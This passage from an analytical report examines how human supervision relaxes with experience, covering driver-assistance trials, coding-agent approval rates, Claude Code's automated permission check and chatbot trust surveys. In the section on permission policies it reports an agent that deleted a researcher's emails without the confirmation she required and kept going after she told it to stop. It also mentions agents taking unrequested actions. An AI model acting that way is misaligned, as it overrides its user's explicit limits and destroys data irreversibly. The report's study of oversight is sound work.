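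Mileage seems the most promising explanation. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the follow-up, suggests that heavy use on roads where the system works well may lead to distraction sooner. The hours per driver, calculated from the table, support this. In the usable video, the average driver in group C had spent two hours with Pilot Assist by the end of week 2, while the averages for groups A and B over the whole month were about 16 and 18 minutes. Group C's attention may have drifted just as the others' did, but within the first few days, which a comparison of two fortnights would not show.

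Some of the drift in groups A and B may also come from people who stopped using the system. Reagan and colleagues suspect that certain drivers tried Pilot Assist cautiously and then gave it up, which would make the average worse even if nobody became less careful. Group B's use of Pilot Assist fell by three-quarters between the two periods, so this effect could be large.

### Learning the timing of the reminders

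*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) examines how drivers respond to a car with features meant to keep them attentive. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering a total of 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

When the steering sensor registered no force, Autopilot showed a grey icon, a written instruction and a flashing blue light. A driver who ignored these for up to 15 seconds usually heard a tone, followed by more tones. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers about 400 metres in that time. If the driver still did not respond, the car eventually slowed down and Autopilot could not be switched back on for the rest of the trip, which the researchers call a lockout.

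The drivers received 3,858 reminders, of which 72 escalated beyond the silent first stage and 16 ended in a lockout.

| Week | Silent reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Silent reminders became 26% more frequent and escalations 64% less frequent. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do something else before the car escalated its reminders. Drivers learned much of this in the first week or so. The average silent reminder was about half a second shorter in week 2 than in week 1 and did not get shorter after that.

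When their hands were off the wheel, drivers took 2.8 seconds to put one back in both week 1 and week 4, so faster reactions alone do not explain why reminders became shorter. Drivers may also have found other ways to end them, such as turning a dial on the steering wheel, which ended about 14% of all reminders. After a reminder stopped, drivers took their hands off again about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1.

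The rate of reminders rose by a quarter, which understates how much drivers' behaviour changed. In week 1, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of reminders, so most were false alarms about hands-off driving. By week 4, that share had dropped to 43%. If these percentages also hold for the reminders with unclear video, reminders to drivers who had both hands off the wheel nearly quadrupled, from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles.

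Evidence about where drivers looked is more mixed. From ten seconds before a silent reminder to ten seconds after it, drivers spent 9 percentage points more of their time looking down or over their shoulders in week 4 than in week 1, but 8 points less looking at the car's central display. These changes nearly cancel out, so the time they spent looking at the road can't have fallen much. They may have looked at the display less because they already knew what the reminder said. But they also spent 9 points more of this time on activities unrelated to driving, which is harder to explain without a drop in attention.

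Lockouts are even harder to interpret, because one driver had 12 of the 16. The steep decline in lockouts therefore mostly reflects how that one person learned. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, which suggests that they had not noticed or understood the message.

The trial shows that drivers adapt quickly to whatever the car measures. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the organisation's president, David Harkey, warns that people will learn that paying attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". The reminders made long lapses rarer. However, the researchers analysed only the moments around reminders, so it remains unknown whether the drivers were more or less attentive over whole trips.

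### Comparing automated and manual driving fairly

Drivers tend to switch on automation on easy stretches of road. They may also choose those stretches to send text messages, whether or not the car is steering. If so, comparing automated driving with the remaining manual driving will overstate how much distraction the automation causes.

For *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (2023), Strayer, Cooper and colleagues at the University of Utah recruited people with no experience of partial automation and lent them cars that had it for six to eight weeks of commuting. On one randomly chosen day each week, the drivers had to leave the automation off. The researchers then coded video from that day and from another day with similar weather.

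On days when the 30 drivers were free to choose, they texted more with the automation on than with it off. The only clear difference from the days when they had to drive manually was that they listened to the radio more. Texting and other secondary tasks became more common over the weeks, but this happened in manual driving too. Texting was unusually rare in the first week and fairly stable after that, possibly because drivers behaved more carefully until they forgot about the cameras.

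This weakens the case that automation by itself makes drivers complacent. It fits the rise in distraction during manual driving in groups A and C of the Volvo trial, but not the results for group B, whose distraction rose only when driver assistance was on. A sample of 30 could also be too small to reveal a moderate difference, especially since the number of drivers with usable video fell from 30 in week 3 to 12 in week 8.

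Other results from Utah do suggest that people supervised the automation less closely. Among drivers who got any warnings from the car, warnings became more frequent over the weeks, even though the share of time with automation on stayed about the same, at more than 70%. In surveys, drivers said they felt increasingly comfortable letting their minds wander.

The team also tested the drivers' attention on the road before and after the weeks of commuting, with a researcher in the car. At first, drivers paid more attention to their surroundings with the automation on than when driving manually. After six to eight weeks, their attention with the automation on had fallen significantly on the simpler of two highways, but not on the more demanding one. Recordings of brain activity showed no decline. Strayer and colleagues view these results fairly positively, because people relaxed where driving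 was easy and used the automation less when conditions got worse. However, having a researcher in the car is likely to keep most people alert, and automation can also fail on easy roads.

### Weeks, hours or events

Dunn and colleagues have proposed that drivers begin in a novelty phase, when they learn what the system can do and use it cautiously. In the post-novelty phase, they know enough to test its limits and turn their attention to other things. The proposal came from comparing two groups of drivers, and nobody had followed the same people through both phases. Newer trials partly fill that gap. Drivers in the Utah trial rarely texted in week 1, and new Tesla drivers had learned to cut reminders short by week 2, so the novelty phase may last only about a week for people who drive regularly.

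Group C's drivers were already heavily distracted in their first fortnight, which makes it doubtful that attention changes on a fixed timetable. Hours of use would be a better measure than weeks, but may not be enough either. In *Long-term is no term* (2025), Nkusi and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) reviewed research on how drivers learn through repeated use, and criticised how loosely researchers use the term "long-term". According to TUM, the review found that people's trust in a system and understanding of it depend on the order and perceived quality of their experiences, not on duration alone.

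That agrees with laboratory findings that early failures can keep trust low long after a system improves. The field trials can't test this properly because they report weeks and miles but not which drivers had a near miss. The main exception is lockouts, and drivers don't necessarily learn from them what the designers intended. One driver had many lockouts before they became rare, perhaps because a lockout feels like a punishment and gives the driver little information about whether the car was about to crash.

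### Whether the change makes driving more dangerous

None of these trials measured crashes. The Volvo analysis covers about 8,600 miles and the Tesla analysis about 12,000, far too few to compare crash rates. Reagan, the Volvo studies' lead author, said in 2020 that investigators had found driver disengagement to be a major factor in every fatal crash they had examined that involved partial automation. But fatal crashes don't represent ordinary driving, and investigators don't examine trips on which lane keeping prevented a distracted driver from crashing.

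Drivers can be more distracted and still be safer if the automation makes each distracted moment less dangerous. As a rough illustration, suppose that all crash risk comes from distracted time and that every distracted minute in a given mode is equally risky. To be as safe as manual driving in weeks 3 and 4, Pilot Assist would have had to reduce the risk of a distracted minute by about 11% in group A, 45% in group C and 61% in group B. Whether it did is unknown. As of 2020, IIHS reported that field tests suggested safety benefits from cruise control, but that neither field tests nor insurance claims showed similar benefits from lane centring.

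In these figures, eating a sandwich and using a phone both count as distractions, although phone use carries a well-established crash risk. The Tesla drivers replaced some long lapses with a larger number of short ones. Long lapses are more dangerous, but IIHS points out that short ones can become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use.

These rates may also not apply to newer cars. The Volvo trials used 2017 models and the Tesla trial a 2020 model, all of which required hands on the wheel. Hands-free systems track the driver's eyes with a camera, so drivers can't satisfy them by nudging the wheel with a knee and will have different limits to learn. Only one of Utah's 30 drivers had such a system, Super Cruise in a Cadillac. Some newer systems also change lanes and handle junctions, which gives drivers more to supervise but perhaps makes them feel less needed. People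 who own their cars may also behave differently. Reagan and colleagues note that another MIT study found far more hands-free driving in Teslas than they had seen among their volunteers in borrowed Volvos. Mueller and colleagues could not tell whether their drivers' habits had settled by week 4, and MIT is now following Tesla owners in their own cars for longer to find out.

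## How people approve more of what AI agents do as they gain experience

Each trial of driver assistance followed at most a few dozen people for a month or two. AI coding agents produce far larger records, because software can log every approval, rejection and interruption. In these records, people approve more as they gain experience, whether an agent is asking to act or submitting finished code. It is less clear whether they have stopped paying attention or found better ways to supervise.

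### Permission for an action and acceptance of finished code

A person can check a coding agent at two points. While the agent works, it may ask permission to run a command, change a file or use the internet. When it finishes, someone decides whether to accept the code, often by reading a diff, which lists the lines that changed. In shared projects, the agent submits its changes as a pull request, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back for revision.

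These checks catch different problems. Later reviewers and tests can still find a bug in finished code, but a command that deletes a database or sends a password to a stranger may leave no trace in the code, and rejecting the code afterwards does not undo the command.

Many developers who carefully review a coding agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers were most lenient about requests to use the internet or connected tools, which 36% often approved without close review, and least lenient about requests to read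 passwords and other sensitive files (21%). Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so a harmful action that got through could easily go unnoticed.

Approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can be sensible. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, incomplete answers and suspiciously fast ones.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

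Claude Code users can approve all of the agent's actions in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

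Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require human approval of every action.

Some evidence suggests that delegating more can reflect skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had a model rate how well each user understood the task. The agent took about five actions in response to a typical prompt from a novice, compared with about 12 for an expert. Firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, was present in 15% of novices' sessions and 28–33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher. But these ratings measure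 knowledge of the task, and someone can use an agent for a year without gaining much of it.

The rival interpretation is that experienced users check less and their extra interruptions don't make up for it. The technology news site The Decoder took a similar view of the data, writing in a heading in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

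The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns is weak evidence of closer supervision, because it leaves out the actions that new users stop by refusing permission. As a rough illustration, suppose a turn contains three permission prompts and a new user refuses 3% of prompts, the average that Anthropic later reported for all users. She refuses something in about 9% of turns and interrupts in 5%, so she steps in during roughly 13% of turns. If she later approves everything in advance and interrupts in 9% of turns, she steps in less often than before.

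Turns may also get longer as users gain experience. If actions per turn grew as much with experience as they do with expertise, from 5 to 12, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions.

In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted the agent to give it missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Similarly, 65% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interruptions therefore show that experienced users are still following the work, but give little evidence of whether these users would stop a dangerous command in time.

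Some commands also take effect too quickly for anyone to interrupt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Approval in advance matters most for irreversible actions, which Anthropic estimates make up only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its developer interface.

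Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy used more safeguards or looked more closely at the requests they still received. Either might have suggested that experienced users had simply changed strategy. The study compared the autonomy developers gave agents in 11 activities with how they handled seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, more autonomy went with more approval without close review, and none of the comparisons with safeguards showed a relationship. However, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

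The doubling of automatic approval may also overstate how much any one person changes. The figure covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have favored automatic approval from the start. Anthropic adds that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been changing a setting they never wanted. It also suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

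### Why people approve almost every prompt

In Anthropic's figures from August 2026, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that people still exercise judgement about what they want done. In the typical session Anthropic analysed, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A plan mostly concerns what to do, while a shell command mostly concerns how to do it. Sending back a plan may also be less disruptive than stopping work halfway through.

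Many users have set their agents to ask for permission less often. Anthropic found that 62% had either told the agent to stop asking about shell commands or used a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 25% of interactive sessions began in that mode. The rules people write tend to be broad. About 5% let the agent run any shell command, and another 43% let it run anything through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows almost as much. Such rules remove many routine requests, so the remaining prompts should be riskier on average, but users still approve nearly all of them.

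The 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, a failure that a high approval rate alone would not show. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

Anthropic did not publish how often testers refused harmless commands, so it is impossible to tell whether they lost the ability to spot danger. If they refused 3% of harmless commands throughout, their sensitivity (d′) fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, and by the end they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If needless refusals instead fell from 3% to 0.5%, sensitivity stayed at about 0.9 and testers became more willing to approve everything. Either way, they approved 19 in 20 dangerous commands late in a session. Among sessions from people's own projects that Anthropic's safety systems had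 already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for.

Interviews suggest several reasons why people approve so much. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about worrying over permissions at first, but the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing. In the survey, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had worked reliably several times. The first developer's account sounds like habituation, the second's is time pressure, and the survey response may be reasonable learning. An approval log would look the same in all three cases, and Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of user preference.

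In the same survey, 76.6% of developers said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, but that may be unusual. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Knowing about security or privacy problems probably doesn't make people careless. People who do more with agents may both hear about more problems and have more requests to get through, and a survey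 at a single point in time can't rule this out. But the results suggest that warning users about the risks may not be enough to make them review actions closely.

If too many prompts wear people out, showing fewer should help. Yan tested one way of doing this with 113 people who were not software professionals. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action separately, a second had an automated reviewer decide, and a third set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each of these, people in the third group could allow the action, forbid it or have the agent ask each time.

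The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people in this group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% in the group that had to approve every action. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to make the agent ask. When it did, they usually agreed, and they had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

This does not directly test habituation, because the session was short and the groups differed in more than the number of prompts. Some of the unrequested actions may also have been welcome. Even so, people who say they want the agent to ask first do not necessarily stop it when it asks.

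### Reviewers who approve more code and comment less

People have more time to examine finished code. An independent dataset from Yu and colleagues covers 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests, written by the 400 people they followed. The researchers divided the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time.

| Tenth of experience | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
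| Approved (%) | 27.9 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 28.1 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Changes requested (%) | 11.2 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 5.6 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first tenth and the last. More than half of all reviews were comments without a decision.

The rise from 30.1% to 36.8% mentioned earlier comes from the same reviews, but it compares the first half of each person's reviews with the second. Averaging over each half hides the low starting point and the high end point. The first five tenths in the table average 29.3% and the last five average 36.7%, close to the published figures for the two halves. If the rise were steady, the gap between the halves would be five-ninths of the gap between the first and last tenths.

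The smaller figure is probably more reliable because it compares people with themselves. For the larger one, it is unclear from the description of the tenths whether everyone contributes equally to the last tenth. If that tenth contains mostly reviews by the 52 people with 50 or more reviews, some of the 14.5 points reflects differences between people. Between the two halves, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% stayed the same.

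Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew. Their main evidence is that comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths, and that the reviewers whose approval rose most also cut back most on comments. They argue that people who had rationally come to trust agents would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. However, the number of comments depends on the problems reviewers find as well as their effort. If agents made fewer mistakes, a diligent reviewer would also approve more and comment less.

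Some of their other checks suggest, though not decisively, that approval didn't rise because the agents got better. Approval depended much more on a reviewer's experience than on the date, which suggests that reviewers changed more than agents did. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, too few to separate the effects of experience and date well. Among people who reviewed several agents' work, approval rose by about 9 or 10 points for each of Codex, Copilot and Devin. That could mean that the reviewers changed or that all three agents improved.

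The researchers also compared agents' code with human code from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, approval of human code had fallen to 29.1%, and agents were about 10 points ahead. This is evidence that reviewers didn't become more lenient in general, but the agents may have improved. Developers may also have started giving agents the easy jobs and keeping the hard ones, which would make human code look worse by comparison. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know how many defects reviewers let through early and late in their experience.

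In *Looks Fine to Me*, a laboratory study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. The researchers planted a defect in one task in each round that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed it in 28% of cases in the first round and 51% in the second, so they caught errors more often as they gained experience.

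Feedback may explain the improvement. Between rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Afterwards, more of the participants' checks produced evidence of the defect, and they were better at recognising it. They did not check more often, as about 92% did something beyond running the required tests in each round. Real reviewers seldom get a prompt report on everything they missed, so they may not know that anything is wrong. In 79% of the cases where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

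People who often delegated tasks to agents were no better at fixing hidden defects than those who rarely did, while people who knew Python better did tend to do better. The researchers also included tasks with obvious failures to see whether these made people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. One correct task should hardly change anyone's opinion of an agent's reliability, so if the effect is real, it looks more like fading attention than learning. But those 11 cases came from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others.

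Outside the laboratory, reviewers also face a growing amount of code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce, and half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Some of the rise in approval may therefore have little to do with trust or habituation, since people can know they are checking too little but lack the time to do more.

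### The change of default in Claude Code

While these habits were forming, Anthropic moved Claude Code from asking users about every file change and shell command to having an automated check review each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the mode on March 24 as a preview on one business plan. Users had to switch it on, and the company recommended using it in isolated environments, where mistakes can do less damage. Anthropic made it available to everyone on July 10.

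On August 14, 143 days after the preview, the automated check became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had picked a different default might get a one-time offer to switch. Large organisations still had to opt in, but Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. The company still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. On October 22, it announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week.

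The October extension matters because many people use those apps for things other than programming. In February, Anthropic suggested that people might be slower to stop approving each action in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. Software is easier to supervise because people can test code before they release it. Yet the default spread from the coding tool to the general apps in about 11 weeks.

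This is oversight relaxation by this report's definition, because the product now requires less checking by people, even if the automated check makes it safer overall. The change removed more human checking for some users than for others. Someone who read every request lost a safeguard unless she changed the setting back. The quarter of sessions that already began with permission checks bypassed had no human approval to remove. Anthropic says the software company Gusto adopted the new mode because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were starting to bypass the checks.

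Anthropic defends the change by arguing that people were already approving almost everything. But Anthropic sells the product and gains if customers can leave agents working for longer. Its announcement also promotes the finding that business customers who use the new mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic commissioned the experiment with paid testers and decided which results to publish, so its evidence that human approval had become nearly worthless deserves more caution than the dates and settings it reports. Still, surveys and experiments by other researchers also found people approving many of the agents' requests without looking closely.

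The new default will make later changes in people's behaviour harder to measure. Usage logs can no longer show how many sessions a typical new user takes to stop approving each action, because many new users never approve actions one by one in the first place. Those who still see every prompt will increasingly be people who chose to, and they are probably more careful than average. If their approval rate falls in 2027, it won't mean users in general have become more careful.

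## How chatbot users' trust and checking change with use

Researchers know how many people use chatbots and what users say about them, but little about how often users check the answers. Companies can log how often people approve a coding agent's actions, but chatbots seldom ask for approval, and people who check a chatbot's answer usually do it elsewhere, by searching the web or asking a colleague. Chatbot use has grown quickly. Trust tends to rise over the first hours or days, but over longer periods people often use chatbots more without trusting them more.

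### How quickly people took up chatbots

Pew Research Center (2026) has tracked the share of American adults who use ChatGPT since 2023.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| Ages 18–29 | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% |
| Ages 30–49 | 21% | 27% | 41% | 55% |
| Ages 50–64 | 13% | 17% | 25% | 37% |
| Ages 65 and over | 4% | 6% | 10% | 19% |

The share of people who told Pew they had ever used ChatGPT nearly doubled from 2023 to 2025. In February 2026, Pew instead asked whether people ever use ChatGPT, and also asked about other chatbots, so the last increase is less certain. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would have said yes to the old question but might say no to the new one. This could explain part of the slowdown among people under 30.

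Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* reports that use of any chatbot grew from a third of adults in 2024 to about half in 2026, though the question wording again changed. Pew also found that about a quarter of Americans, or roughly half of all users, use chatbots daily.

Growth in chatbot use has also shifted toward older people. Between 2025 and 2026, use rose by 3 percentage points among adults under 30 and by 9 among those over 65. New users therefore differ from those who started in 2023, which can change the average level of trust among users.

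### Studies that return to the same users

Shah, Rexin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 computer science students three times about their trust in GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant with a chat window. About half had never used Copilot before. The students rated their trust at the start of a lecture and again about an hour later, after a demonstration and a short exercise. They rated it a third time after a ten-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a large program.

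Students' average trust in Copilot rose throughout, but the share reporting a fall in trust also grew, from 16.9% after the lecture to 36.6% after the project. Those who lost trust often blamed incorrect suggestions. After the project, students stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to verify or correct its work. Real use seems to have divided students more than the lecture did, perhaps because an instructor's demonstration shows a tool at its best.

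Trust can also rise within a single task. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people writing with a language model trusted it more with each exchange, while their confidence in their own ability fell. If people delegate by comparing their trust with their self-confidence, as the classic model assumes, both changes would lead them to hand over more of the work.

Over longer periods, people may find a tool more useful without finding it more reliable. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) surveyed employees of a research organisation at two points while they had access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. Scientists' average rating of its usefulness rose from 0.42 to 1.09, and they also found it easier to use. Their rating of its reliability barely changed, from 0.96 to 0.94.

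In a six-month study of students and staff at a German institute of technology, reliability ratings seemed to rise, but the data are weak. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a panel study, but people left and joined between waves. Of the 36 people in the second wave, at least 15 had not answered the first and at least 13 did not answer the third.

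| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Used AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Perceived reliability, 1 to 8 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| "Data safety", 1 to 8 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Called private use "not cheating" | 76% | 83% | 65% |
| Called professional use "not cheating" | 57% | 69% | 70% |
| Called use in academic theses "cheating" | 67% | 39% | 70% |

Perceived reliability rose only between the first two waves, when many new people joined. Treating the waves as separate samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 1.6 points for the rise from the first wave to the third.

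The fall in the data-safety score from 5.9 to 4.9 may mean the opposite of what Hümmer and colleagues conclude. They interpret it as growing caution about how AI companies handle data. But in the team's earlier paper on the first wave, *Cultural Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Cummings-Koether, Durner and colleagues (2025) describe a scale from 1 (protected) to 8 (unsafe) and interpret 5.9 as a sign of unease. The scale runs in the same direction in the paper on the third wave, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025). If those two papers are right, people worried less about their data as they used AI more.

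The views on theses are also doubtful evidence of change. The percentages correspond to 14 of 21 people, then 14 of 36, then 16 of 23. The shifts more likely came from different people answering than from the same people relaxing their standards and then restoring them within six months. Acceptance did depend on context, though, since most participants in the first and last waves accepted AI in private life and at work but considered it cheating in a thesis.

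### Why failures don't always reduce use

Between April and June 2025, Beacock and colleagues used diaries, interviews and observation in homes and offices to study what keeps people using chatbots. Among people who felt that AI had made them more capable, even serious failures rarely changed how much they used it.

One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she credited it with much larger benefits, including helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

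Continuing to use a chatbot after such a failure can be reasonable, and does not show that a person has stopped checking it. The business owner might still trust it for personal advice but never rely on it for a deadline again. The researchers recorded whether people kept using chatbots, but did not measure how many errors those people caught. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells a chatbot.

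*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts came to trust an AI planning system although they recognised its imperfections. The system's consistency and transparency mattered to their trust, as did its performance. A planner who knows where a system usually goes wrong can rely on it elsewhere, and may check it less often but choose better what to check.

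### Developers use AI more and say they trust it less

People can use AI tools more while trusting them less, as shown by yearly surveys of software developers run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website. The share using AI tools grew from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). From 2024 to 2025, trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*.

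Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives other figures for the same decline, from 40% to 29%. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) mentions both 29% and 33% for 2025, and reports that 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy. The figures may cover different groups of respondents, but both pairs show a drop of 10 or 11 points.

In 2026 trust seemed to rebound spectacularly. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announces that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier. The new question, however, offered very different answers:

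| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 2025 and 2026 results cannot be compared. Counting every answer with some form of "I trust it" puts trust at 87% in 2026, while counting only those who trust AI for many tasks puts it at 23%, which would be a fall from 2025. A developer who trusts output only after checking it could reasonably have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and been counted as trusting in 2026 without changing her mind.

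Developers' general attitudes to AI tools became much less favourable between 2024 and 2025, then changed little in 2026. The share with a favourable view fell from 72.0% in 2024 to 59.7% in 2025, then rose to 62.0% in 2026. The share with an unfavourable view rose from 6.4% to 20.4%, and then to 21.5%.

Other developers show a similar combination of high use and low trust. In a 2025 survey of 1,095 people who work with Solidity, a programming language for blockchain contracts, 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% said they distrusted the output. A single survey can't show whether this gap between use and trust has grown.

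### Whether newcomers, experience or employers explain the gap

If sceptics start using AI later than enthusiasts, they will pull down the average. The numbers allow a rough test of this explanation. If nobody stopped using AI between 2024 and 2025, newcomers made up 17 of every 79 users in 2025, or about 22%. Suppose earlier users had kept their 43% level of trust and not one newcomer trusted AI. Average trust would then have been

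(62 × 43% + 17 × 0%) / 79 = 33.7%

which is still slightly above the 33% that the survey found. If newcomers were half as likely to trust AI as earlier users, they would account for less than half of the drop. And if non-users answered the question too, people who started using AI were already part of the earlier average, so their arrival explains even less.

The sample may have changed in other ways. Our World in Data notes that the respondents are not a random sample and that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Trust also varies by country. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* puts it at 56% in India and 22% in Germany. If a tenth of the sample had shifted from India to Germany, average trust would have fallen by 3.4 points. Sceptical newcomers and a moderate change in the sample could together explain much of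 the drop, but probably not all of it.

It is also doubtful that inexperienced people are more sceptical. *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025) found in interviews with user interface designers that junior staff often did not recognise the need to verify AI's answers. Students learning to program, at 37.4%, were somewhat more trusting in 2025 than developers as a whole. But these findings concern people new to a profession, not late adopters of AI, some of whom are experienced people who resisted using it.

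A more promising explanation is that users run into the tools' faults. According to The Decoder, developers complained about code that was "almost right, but not quite", and most spent more time than expected fixing it. Such faults may become obvious only when people use AI for real work, as Shah and colleagues' students did. Trust can fall even while the tools improve, because people give them harder tasks and expect more of them.

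However, people who use AI more often tend to view it more positively. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71% of daily users view AI favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that university students who used ChatGPT more often trusted it more, while familiarity alone made no difference. Neither result settles whether experience raises or lowers trust, since people who like a tool use it more and those who found too many faults may have cut back. Experience probably raises some people's trust and lowers others', depending on what they use AI for.

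Employers may also require people to use tools they distrust. Stack Overflow says that "everybody is being asked to get onboard or get left behind", but gives no figures on how many employers do this. Pressure at work would explain why use rises without trust. It would explain why trust falls only if the people under pressure are sceptics who would otherwise not have used the tools.

Students' use of AI also rose as their trust in it fell, even though most have no employer requiring them to use it. Their use rose from 63.0% in 2024 to 73.3% in 2025, while the share with moderate or high trust in its accuracy fell from 49.1% to 37.4%. New users alone cannot explain the drop in trust, because even if none of them trusted AI, they would have lowered the share only to about 42%.

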